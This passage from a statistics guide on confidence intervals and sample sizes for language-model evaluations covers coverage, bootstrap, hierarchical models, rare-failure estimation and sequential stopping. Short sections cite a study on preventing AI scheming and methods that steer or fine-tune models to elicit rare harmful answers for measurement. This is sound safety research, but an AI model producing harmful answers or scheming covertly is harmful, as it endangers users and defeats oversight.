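The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals avoid this collapse, but their coverage is not exactly 95% either, and it rises and falls as the number of runs or the true rate changes. Coverage is the total probability of the success counts whose intervals contain the true rate. When a small change leaves the true rate just outside one count's interval, coverage drops by that count's entire probability.

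In an example from Brown and colleagues, converted here to pass rates, the 95% Wald interval with 100 runs has a coverage of 95.2% at a true pass rate of 0.894 but 91.1% at 0.893. Coverage drops because the interval after 94 passes starts at about 0.8935, so it contains 0.894 but not 0.893, and the probability of exactly 94 passes is about 4% at these rates.

The Jeffreys interval's coverage can jump even further near a perfect score. If the true rate is 0.95, a perfect score on 48 runs gives an interval that starts at 0.949 and contains the true rate, but a perfect score on 49 runs gives one that starts just above 0.950 and misses it. The model passes all 49 runs about 8% of the time, so the extra run cuts coverage from 96.8% to 88.4%.

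The Wilson interval can miss a true success rate very close to 1 after a single failure, but not after a perfect score. When n is large, the interval's upper end after one failure is about 1 − 0.1765/n. If the true rate is slightly higher than this, the interval contains it only when every run passes. The chance of that is about e^(−0.1765), or 83.8%, however large n is, so more runs don't raise the interval's lowest coverage.

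Dips like these are much smaller for pass rates in the middle of the range, because each count whose interval only just includes or excludes the true rate is unlikely. If the true rate is 0.5, for example, the probability of exactly 40 passes in 100 is only 1.1%. Near a pass rate of 1, a few counts have most of the probability, so coverage falls noticeably when the interval for one of them excludes the true rate.

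According to Brown and colleagues, any method that always gives the same interval for the same count will show noticeable oscillation. Adding a random element could smooth it out, but then two evaluators who both saw 9 passes in 10 runs would report different intervals. Choosing a "lucky" number of runs isn't practical either, because which numbers are lucky depends on the true rate, which is unknown.

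The expected number of failures is a better guide to how far coverage can dip. Brown and colleagues found that, across pass rates that would produce at least one failure on average, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage approaches 92% as the number of runs grows, while the Wald interval's approaches 86%. With at least five expected failures, the limits are 93.6% and 87.0%. The Wilson interval's deepest dips therefore occur only when a model is so reliable that the evaluation would produce fewer than one failure on average.

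### How the choice of true rates changes the results

An average over many true rates can hide large differences between them. The table below gives the exact coverage for 20 runs.

| True pass rate | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.98 | 33.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.99 | 18.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

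The percentile bootstrap has the same coverage as the Wald interval in all four rows, if an interval's ends count as part of it. Both methods will therefore look much worse in a simulation with many true rates near 1 than in one with few. Agresti and Coull found that the Wald interval's average coverage with 15 results is 81.9% when the rates are spread evenly, but it is 69.1% over Arawjo's twelve rates. Much of the gap comes from perfect and zero scores, which make up 12.5% of all evaluations when the rates are spread evenly (2/(n + 1) for n results) but 26.5% with Arawjo's rates.

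The lowest coverage found in a simulation also depends on which success rates are tested. Arawjo's highest rate was 0.98, just below 0.985, where the Wilson interval's coverage with ten runs falls to 86%. The study's lowest Wilson coverage, 90.8%, is therefore not the lowest possible.

The uniform prior did worse at a true success rate of 0.98. After 9 passes in 10, its interval ends at 0.977, so it covers 0.98 only when all ten runs pass, which happens 82% of the time. This probably explains why the other Bayesian interval in Arawjo's comparison averaged 94.9% coverage but fell to 81.0% in the worst case. The Jeffreys prior is better for models that rarely fail because it gives more weight to rates near 1.

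Arawjo also tested the methods on real results, drawing small random samples from various models' results on existing benchmarks and treating each model's score on the full benchmark as the true value. The percentile bootstrap did much better in this test.

| Results in the sample | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85.5% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| 30 | 90.9% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
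| 50 | 93.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 94.9% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The likely reason is that these models had fewer scores near 0 or 1. Their Wilson intervals were wider on average than in the simulation with twelve rates, which is consistent with more scores in the middle. Arawjo also left out one model-benchmark pair because its accuracy was near zero. Many of the models were small or several years old, including Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o mini. A current leading model would get near-perfect scores on many of the same benchmarks, which would bring the bootstrap's coverage closer to the simulated figures.

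This also resolves an apparent conflict with Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), which recommends the bootstrap. Its simulation used 100, 200 or 400 prompts and a true rate of 0.70. Even with one run per prompt, the bootstrap covered the true rate 95.2% to 96.0% of the time. At that rate, about 30 of 100 prompts fail, and a perfect score is practically impossible.

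Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 results. This minimum is sensible but not enough for a near-perfect score, because the bootstrap interval has zero width if every result is a pass. The chance of a perfect score is about e^(−f), where f is the expected number of failures. With 100 prompts and a true pass rate of 0.99, f is 1 and the chance is 37%. Before using the bootstrap for a pass rate, an evaluator should therefore check for plenty of both passes and failures, as well as plenty of prompts.

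### F-scores and partial credit

The Wilson and Jeffreys formulas need a count of passes, so they don't apply to an F1 score or an average of partial marks. The bootstrap works for both, but it still performs poorly with small samples. In simulations with the same four sample sizes, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true score less often than intended, while intervals from a Bayesian alternative contained it about as often as intended.

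The alternative starts from the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The evaluator adds 1 to each count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each random draw gives plausible probabilities for the four outcomes. The evaluator calculates F1 for a few thousand draws and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

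If a model finds all 8 real cases among 20 items and raises no false alarms, its F1 is 1 and the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Dirichlet method gives an interval of 0.71 to 0.99. Bowyer and colleagues' test favored the Dirichlet method because they drew the true probabilities from the prior it assumes, as they did with the uniform prior for a pass rate.

For partial marks between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a logit-transformed t interval. This method converts the mean m to ln(m/(1 − m)), which can take any value, and its standard error s to s/(m(1 − m)). The evaluator calculates an ordinary t interval from these two values and converts both ends back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For 20 marks with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval is 0.805 to 0.952, compared with 0.830 to 0.970 without the conversion.

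On simulated marks, the method's coverage averaged 95.1% and was 90.4% at worst. The percentile bootstrap's coverage averaged 90.7% and was 37.4% at worst. If all the marks are identical, the standard error is zero, and Arawjo's software switches to a Clopper-Pearson interval.

### A hierarchical model for grouped results

None of these methods accounts for groups of related results, such as several questions about one passage or several runs of one prompt. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, the coverage of the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals was too low. With few data, coverage was also too low for clustered standard errors and a clustered bootstrap. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model stayed close to the intended coverage at every sample size.

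A hierarchical model describes the results at two levels. Applied to repeated runs, it assumes that each prompt has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the runs of a prompt are independent given that rate:

- θ is the average pass rate over the population of prompts, with a uniform prior.
- d measures how similar the prompts are. Its prior is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.
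- Each prompt's pass rate comes from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), which has a mean of θ.
- The number of passes in R runs of a prompt is binomial with that prompt's rate.

Averaging over a prompt's unknown pass rate gives a beta-binomial distribution for its number of passes. The intraclass correlation is then 1/(1 + d). The language model passes most prompts almost always or almost never when d is small, and passes all prompts at nearly the same rate when d is large.

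For example, let the mean pass rate θ be 0.8 and d be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt. A prompt then passes all five of its runs with probability 61% and fails all five with probability 6%. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.8, the probabilities would be 33% and 0.03%. An evaluator who sees many prompts with five passes and a few with none can infer that d is small. Running the same prompts again then adds little information about new prompts.

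The model has no simple formula for its interval, so Bowyer and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors and weight each pair by the probability of the observed results under that pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to the weights and take percentiles of θ. The calculation took at most 0.2 seconds in their tests. The version below is for N prompts with R runs each.

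```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

# x holds the number of passes for each prompt, out of R runs
tally = np.bincount(x, minlength=R + 1)   # prompts with 0, 1, ..., R passes

K = 200_000
theta = rng.uniform(size=K)
d = rng.exponential(size=K)
a, b = d * theta, d * (1 - theta)

logp = betabinom.logpmf(np.arange(R + 1), R, a[:, None], b[:, None])
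logw = logp @ tally
w = np.exp(logw - logw.max())
w /= w.sum()

pick = rng.choice(K, size=K, p=w)
new_prompts = np.quantile(theta[pick], [0.025, 0.975])
useful_draws = 1 / np.sum(w**2)

# The same draws give an interval for pass^5 on new prompts
i = np.arange(5)
pass5 = np.prod((a[pick, None] + i) / (d[pick, None] + i), axis=1)
pass5_interval = np.quantile(pass5, [0.025, 0.975])
```

The code uses more than 10,000 draws because most pairs get almost no weight when there are many prompts. If only a few hundred draws are useful, the ends of the interval will be noisy and K should be larger.

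The result depends on the prior for d more than the simulations show. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the true average pass rate so that it no longer matched its prior, coverage stayed close to the intended level, but they always drew d from the distribution that the analysis assumes. That distribution implies an average correlation of about 0.6, which is plausible for repeated runs of one prompt, and only about a one in 8,000 chance of a correlation below 0.1. Tasks from the same software repository had a typical correlation of about 0.04 in Qiu's study, so the interval for such tasks would probably be much too wide. An evaluator could instead draw the correlation ρ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set d = (1 − ρ)/ρ, but the published simulations do not test this prior.

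The beta distribution is also an assumption. It can describe prompts whose success rates cluster near 0 and 1, which is common, but not a benchmark with a third cluster in the middle.

### Less evidence for repeated runs

Statisticians can calculate the coverage of single-run intervals exactly, and two independent simulations for language-model evaluations support the same choices. There is less evidence for repeated runs. Arawjo's software includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but the study leaves its validation to future work. The Indeed simulation and the one based on LeetCode results each used about 100 prompts or more, and the Indeed simulation used a true success rate far from 1.

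The cluster bootstrap can be unreliable when there are few prompts and scores are near perfect, even with many runs per prompt. Suppose a model always passes 95% of the prompts in a population and always fails the rest. A random sample of 20 prompts has a 36% chance of containing no failing prompt. If it contains none, every run passes, whether there are five per prompt or 500, and the cluster bootstrap gives a zero-width interval at 100%. That interval misses the true rate of 95%, so the method's coverage cannot exceed 64%.

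The Wilson interval with an effective sample size handles this example better. Because the runs of each prompt always agree, it becomes an ordinary Wilson interval for 20 trials, which is 0.84 to 1 if all 20 prompts pass. For correlations between 0 and 1, the method relies on an estimate that is unstable with few prompts. In that case it is worth also calculating the hierarchical interval and reporting the wider of the two.

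### Which method to use

The recommendations below are for 95% intervals. Unless otherwise noted in a row, they assume independent prompts and, when there is more than one prompt, the new-prompt target.

| Data | Method | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with repeated runs, or many prompts with one run each | Wilson or Jeffreys | Strong: exact calculations and simulations |
| The same, with no failures or only one or two | Wilson or modified Jeffreys; Clopper-Pearson if overconfidence would be costly | Strong, though Wilson coverage can fall to about 84% at rates very close to 1 |
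| Partial marks between 0 and 1, fewer than 100 prompts | Logit-transformed t interval | Moderate: one simulation study |
| F1 score, fewer than 100 items | Dirichlet posterior | Moderate: one study, with a matching prior |
| Several runs per prompt, fewer than about 100 prompts | Hierarchical beta-binomial model, or Wilson with an effective sample size | Limited: the model's test used a matching prior for d |
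| Several runs per prompt, about 100 prompts or more, many passes and failures | Cluster bootstrap, or the standard error of the prompts' averages | Moderate: simulations with mid-range scores |
| Several runs per prompt, and every run passes | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson, counting each prompt once | Follows from the single-run case; cautious if runs vary |
| Several runs per prompt, fixed-benchmark target | Standard error √(W/(NR)) | Moderate with about 100 prompts; unreliable when W is near zero |
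| Prompts from only a few sources | Ordinary interval, widened using a correlation estimated from other data | Limited: one study of two benchmarks |

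## How many runs and prompts to collect

To calculate how many runs to collect, an evaluator first decides how narrow the interval must be. The number also depends on whether the result should describe one prompt, a fixed benchmark or new prompts, and on the pass rate, because showing that failures are very rare takes far more runs than estimating a pass rate near 50%.

### Runs of a single prompt

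When half of n runs pass, each end of the 95% Wilson interval is 1.96/(2√(n + 3.84)) from the center. No other result gives a wider interval for the same n, so this half-width is a safe basis for planning when the pass rate is unknown.

| Runs | Half-width at a rate of 0.5 | Half-width at a rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.226 | 0.158 |
| 30 | 0.168 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.060 |
| 400 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
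| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

Solving the formula for n gives 0.96/h² − 3.84 runs for a half-width of h. A half-width of 0.10 requires 93 runs, 0.05 requires 381 and 0.01 requires 9,601.

How narrow the interval needs to be depends on the question. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, which repeated a single coding task, estimates that detecting one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and that telling apart different agents that used the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

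### Runs and prompts on a benchmark

For a benchmark, the calculation uses the between-prompt variance B and the within-prompt variance W, which were 0.119 and 0.041 in the earlier example with 99 programming problems. To estimate the expected score on exactly those problems to within 1 percentage point, the evaluator needs R = W × (1.96/0.01)²/99 ≈ 16 runs of each problem.

To estimate the success rate on new problems of the same kind, the evaluator needs more problems rather than more runs of the same ones. Running 246 problems once each gives an interval with a half-width of 5 percentage points, and running 683 once each reduces it to 3.

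If new prompts are free, one run per prompt is always best for the new-prompt target. With a budget of 1,000 runs, running 1,000 prompts once each gives the score a variance of (B + W)/1,000 and a standard error of 1.3 points. Running 200 prompts five times each raises the variance to (5B + W)/1,000 and the standard error to 2.5 points.

Good prompts are rarely free, however, because someone has to write them and check the answers. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_r the cost of a run. A budget C then pays for N = C/(c_p + R × c_r) prompts, and substituting this into the variance (B + W/R)/N gives

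(B + W/R)(c_p + R × c_r)/C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on R, which are B × c_r × R and W × c_p/R. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of runs per prompt is therefore

R* = √(W × c_p/(B × c_r))

Suppose a run costs $0.50 and the variances are the same as in the programming example. If a new prompt costs $1, R* is 0.8, so one run per prompt is best. If an expert has to write and check each prompt at a cost of $50, R* is 5.9, or about six runs per prompt. The table shows what a budget of $10,000 buys in each case.

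| Runs per prompt | Prompts at $1 each | Half-width | Prompts at $50 each | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,666 | 1.0 points | 198 | 5.6 points |
| 6 | 2,500 | 1.4 points | 188 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 909 | 2.3 points | 166 | 5.3 points |

With costly prompts, the choice of R hardly matters. Zhou and colleagues apply this formula to their LeetCode data and calculate that five runs per problem are best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If the true ratio is ten times higher, using five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than the best choice of R would, and if it is ten times lower, 9% wider.

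They also say that repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, which is where R* passes 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and for the same budget, two runs per problem give a lower variance than one only when c_p/c_r is above 2B/W, or about 7 on their figures.

A single run per prompt can't separate B from W, so choosing R requires a pilot with two or three runs of each prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pilots of two or three runs on half the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because the remaining error came from the choice of problems.

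### Counting runs without a failure

When a very reliable model passes every run, it is often useful to know how high its failure rate could still be. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate f at which n passes in a row have a 5% probability, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

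The exact number of runs is ln 0.05/ln(1 − f), rounded up. Allowing for one failure takes nearly 60% more.

| Pass rate to demonstrate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | About 474,000 |

A model usually has to be much better than the target to pass such a test. A model with a true pass rate of 99.9% gets through 299 runs without a failure 74% of the time, but one with a rate of 99.5% does so only 22% of the time, even though both rates exceed 99%. For a claim about new prompts, each of the 299 runs should use a different prompt.

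The required pass rate can be calculated from the number of runs the system will do in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. For a 90% chance that 1,000 runs all pass, the failure rate must be at most about 1 in 9,500. Demonstrating that rate takes 28,434 test runs without a failure.

If a model never fails in testing, the results give only an upper limit on its failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which o4-mini AS never misgraded in 2,800 runs. This model is a variant of OpenAI's o4-mini from a study on preventing scheming, or covert misbehavior. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. The paper also points out that if two versions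 of a model both have no failures, nobody can tell from those runs which fails less often.

### Concentrating on inputs that cause failures

Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more runs than putting a limit on it. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 10 million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reduce the number by testing the inputs that are most likely to cause failures. ("Five nines" means a pass rate of 99.999%.)

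One study turned the names and numbers in nine grade-school math problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures were concentrated in certain versions. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 82% of the failures on one problem occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

Their search for such values uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw versions of the problem at random, with every value of each variable equally likely.
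2. Run the model and keep the versions it gets wrong.
3. Make the values in those versions more likely in the next round of draws.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.

Counting failures in the resulting sample would greatly overstate the failure rate, so each failure gets a weight. The weight is the version's original probability divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme. This technique is called importance sampling.

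For example, suppose a variable has 100 equally likely values, and the model fails half the time on one of them and never on the others. The true failure rate is 0.5%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would produce about five failures. If the new scheme picks the bad value half the time, 1,000 runs would produce about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 250 × 0.02/1,000, again 0.5%, but its standard error is about one-eighth as large. Ordinary sampling would need about 66 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

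The search may overlook some kinds of failure. If the new scheme almost never draws a version that also causes failures, the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a single failure with a very large weight will make it far too high. Kim and colleagues therefore draw 10% to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10.

The savings ranged from none to a factor of 156, and most were above a factor of 2. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with failure defined as most of 16 answers being wrong. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same problem was only a factor of 1.06. Voting removes occasional random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. On a problem that the model got wrong 2.6% of the time, even 16-answer votes gave no saving.

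These figures are somewhat optimistic for a new evaluation. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the most efficient one, whereas an evaluator must choose one in advance. They also count a vote as one inference, no matter how many answers it uses.

The method requires a way to generate inputs with known probabilities and known correct answers, and it works only if failures depend on identifiable features of the input. It is less suited to the single-run pass rate, where more of the failures are random. Most of the measured success rates were below five nines (99.999%). On one problem, the three models failed between 0.025% and 0.061% of the time, at least 25 times the 0.001% that five nines allows. For some model-problem pairs, a million samples contained no failures, which gives a 99% interval of 0 to 0.00053% for the failure rate.

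### Rare outputs from the same prompt

Other recent methods keep the prompt fixed and look for rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

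To make harmful answers more common, their method adds a vector to the model's internal activity. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model to fail more often and weight its outputs the same way.

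Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, is for failures that fine-tuning has made rare. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and continues in that direction until failures are common. It uses those failures to estimate the failure rate and how quickly that rate falls as the probabilities return to those of the real model.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause many outputs partway through, copy those that seem to be heading toward a failure and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the guesses about which outputs will fail are poor.

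| Method | What it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Access to the model's internal activity; examples of safe and unsafe text | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, at failure rates around 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang, Mittal and colleagues | The model's weights; a training signal that points toward the failure | Over 800 times more efficient on average for rates below 1 in 10 million, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters |
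| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from the model before and after fine-tuning | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three, using up to about 1,000 labeled outputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to the model's internal activity | More efficient than direct sampling, with no second model to train |

The efficiency figures come from different models, failures and measures of error, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 800-fold gain, for instance, is for events such as the appearance of a particular token, which software can check exactly. All four methods need more access than most commercial services give. Someone who can only send prompts and read answers is limited to direct counting or an input search like Kim and colleagues'.

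These estimators can fail without visible signs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly edits an output and accepts or rejects each edit. The method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also found estimates that fell to zero in tests on models with one to four layers. Their own method was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted more. A sensible precaution is to try an estimator first on a failure common enough to count directly.

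### Stopping when the result looks good

An interval is less reliable if the evaluator checks it as the runs come in and stops once it supports the desired conclusion. The evaluation is then more likely to stop after lucky results than after unlucky ones.

Suppose a company needs to show a pass rate of at least 99%, and the model's true rate is just below that. The evaluator plans to do 299 runs and approve the model if none fail. If a run fails, the evaluator extends the test to a total of 473 runs and allows one failure, then to 628 runs with two failures, then to 773 with three. Used alone, each of these tests would wrongly approve the model at most 5% of the time.

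| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance of wrongly approving the model by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

For two-sided 95% intervals and roughly normal data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value has doubled from 5% by the fourth equally spaced look and reaches 19% by the tenth. With unlimited looks, a miss is eventually certain.

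Stopping when the interval is narrow enough does less harm, since the evaluator is not waiting for a particular answer. But the interval is narrower when passes and failures are unevenly split. The Wilson interval is 0.28 wide after 10 passes in 10 runs and 0.45 wide after 8 passes in 10, so this rule is also more likely to stop after a lucky streak.

### Fixed plans and planned looks

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and report the interval only at the end. The evaluator can watch the results as they arrive, provided they don't affect when the runs stop.

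Another option is to plan a fixed number of looks at the results and use a stricter standard at each. Pocock's method, used in clinical trials, replaces 1.96 with a larger number, such as 2.41 for five looks, to keep the total error rate at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost.

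To decide only which of two pass rates is closer to the truth, Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs fewer runs on average than a fixed plan. After each run, it compares how probable the results are under the two rates and stops when the ratio is extreme enough. To distinguish 90% from 80% with error rates of 5% and 10%, a fixed plan needs about 100 runs, while Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 whichever rate is true. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives 52 runs for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, but the second figure is too low.

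### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every run and stop for any reason.

An evaluator can build a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler for each candidate pass rate. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true rate. Fair bets have no expected profit, and by Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes them has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator rejects every candidate whose gambler reaches $20, and so rejects the true rate at most 5% of the time, however often anyone checks the results.

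If the gambler spreads the first dollar evenly over all pass rates, the wealth after x passes in n runs is the average probability of the observed sequence over those rates, divided by its probability at the candidate rate. After 10 passes in 10 runs, the average is 1/11. For a candidate of 0.5, the probability is 1/1,024, so the gambler has $93 and the evaluator rejects 0.5. The interval runs from 0.583 to 1, while the Wilson interval starts at 0.722.

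```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.special import betaln, xlogy, xlog1py

def sequence_interval(x, n, alpha=0.05):
    p = np.linspace(0, 1, 10_001)          # candidate pass rates
    log_wealth = (betaln(x + 1, n - x + 1)
                  - xlogy(x, p) - xlog1py(n - x, -p))
    kept = p[log_wealth < np.log(1 / alpha)]
    return kept.min(), kept.max()
```

The table compares interval half-widths when 50% of runs pass. The last column uses a simpler method from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). It divides the 5% error among all possible looks at the data and extends the interval by √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)) on each side of the observed pass rate, where δ_n = 0.3/(π²n²).

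| Runs | Wilson, one look | Betting sequence | Divided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.168 | 0.254 | 0.428 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.259 |
| 400 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.095 |

The betting sequence needs about 270 runs to reach a half-width of 0.10, compared with 93 for an interval computed once, after all the runs. This makes it a poor choice when the evaluator knows in advance how many runs to do. It is useful when a clear result might let the evaluator stop much earlier.

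*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a half-width of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)). This is narrower than the betting sequence at 1,000 runs, but it is unsafe because it shrinks slightly too fast as n grows. A refinement of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that if the true rate is 0.5, the interval is certain to miss it eventually.

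### Sequential methods on language models

Several groups have tested these methods on language models. *CELEUS* (2026) stopped each evaluation when the interval was 0.05 wide, and the final interval missed the true score less than 5% of the time on every dataset. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, built a betting test for systems of several agents and measured an error rate of at most 4.7%. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, used one of these methods to find the best five of 15 models. Before each question, their method chooses which models will answer it, based on which comparisons are still in doubt. It needed 35.5% to 38.4% fewer answers than an earlier method with the same guarantee, which already stopped questioning models whose place was clear.

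Choosing questions strategically helps less reliably. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model, but on some datasets, picking questions at random narrowed the interval faster. Random order also matters because stopping early will overstate the score if a benchmark starts with its easiest questions.

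The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop stops testing a prompt, or a whole task, when a Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested it on nine evaluations of about 2,000 runs each. It cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from those of the full evaluations by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison shows that the scores changed little after the stopping point, but it does not measure how often the intervals contain the true rate.

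When the measured success rate is below 1%, optstop by default treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. It makes no such adjustment near 100%, so someone looking for rare failures should record each failure as a 1 and each pass as a 0.

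## Using the interval to accept, compare and report

Evaluators usually measure a pass rate to decide something, such as whether to release an agent or which of two models to use. The score alone is a poor guide because a model can meet a threshold or outscore another model by luck.

### Accepting a system

Suppose a company requires a pass rate of 95%, and a model passes 48 of 50 runs of a prompt. The observed rate is 96%, but the 95% Wilson interval is 86.5% to 98.9%, so the true rate could be well below the requirement. If the company approved every model that passed at least 48 of 50 runs, it would approve a model with a true rate of 94% about 42% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% about 11%.

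Comparing the requirement with the lower end of the interval is safer. The company can accept the model if the lower end is above the requirement, and reject it if the whole interval is below. Here the requirement lies inside the interval, so the company needs more runs or has to weigh the consequences of a wrong approval against those of a wrong rejection. When only a shortfall matters, a one-sided 95% lower bound is enough. For 48 passes in 50, it is 0.886 by the Wilson method and 0.879 by Clopper-Pearson, so the company could claim a pass rate of at least 87% but not 90%.

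The number of extra runs depends on how far the model's pass rate is above the requirement. If the model kept passing 96% of its runs, the one-sided Wilson bound would reach 90% after about 70 runs but take about 1,290 to reach 95%. The evaluator should still choose the number in advance. If the requirement concerns new prompts, the lower bound must come from an interval for new prompts.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

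People often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for the first is 74% to 89%. The post suggests that, since the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better.

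That conclusion is right for these scores, but overlap is weak evidence for it. When both scores have the same standard error, s, their 95% intervals separate only if the gap is more than 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. But if the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both models tend to fail on the same prompts, the standard error of the difference is s, and a gap of 1.96s is enough.

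The table shows how often three rules would name a winner when the models are equally good.

| Rule for naming a winner | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bars of one standard error do not overlap | 16% | 4.6% |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | 5% | 5% |

The overlap rule gives few false positives, but it misses many real differences. When a real difference is large enough that the interval for the difference detects it 80% of the time, the overlap rule detects it only 51% of the time if the scores are independent and 13% if their correlation is 0.5.

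Bars of one standard error lead to the opposite mistake when scores are independent. Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that AI companies often plot such bars, and that readers take a gap between them as near-certain proof of a difference. The post also notes that when two 95% intervals only just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equal.)

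Two 95% intervals that don't overlap show a difference, whatever the correlation between the two estimates, because the standard error of the difference is never more than the sum of their standard errors. If the intervals overlap, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

When two models attempt the same prompts, the evaluator should subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt and average the differences. A prompt that is hard for both models lowers both scores but barely affects the difference. Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing the results in this way makes the comparison more precise when the models' results are positively correlated, as they usually are.

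Suppose model A passes 80 of 100 prompts and model B passes 88, with one run each. Their Wilson intervals overlap (0.711 to 0.867 for A and 0.802 to 0.930 for B). Whether B is reliably better depends on which prompts each model passed.

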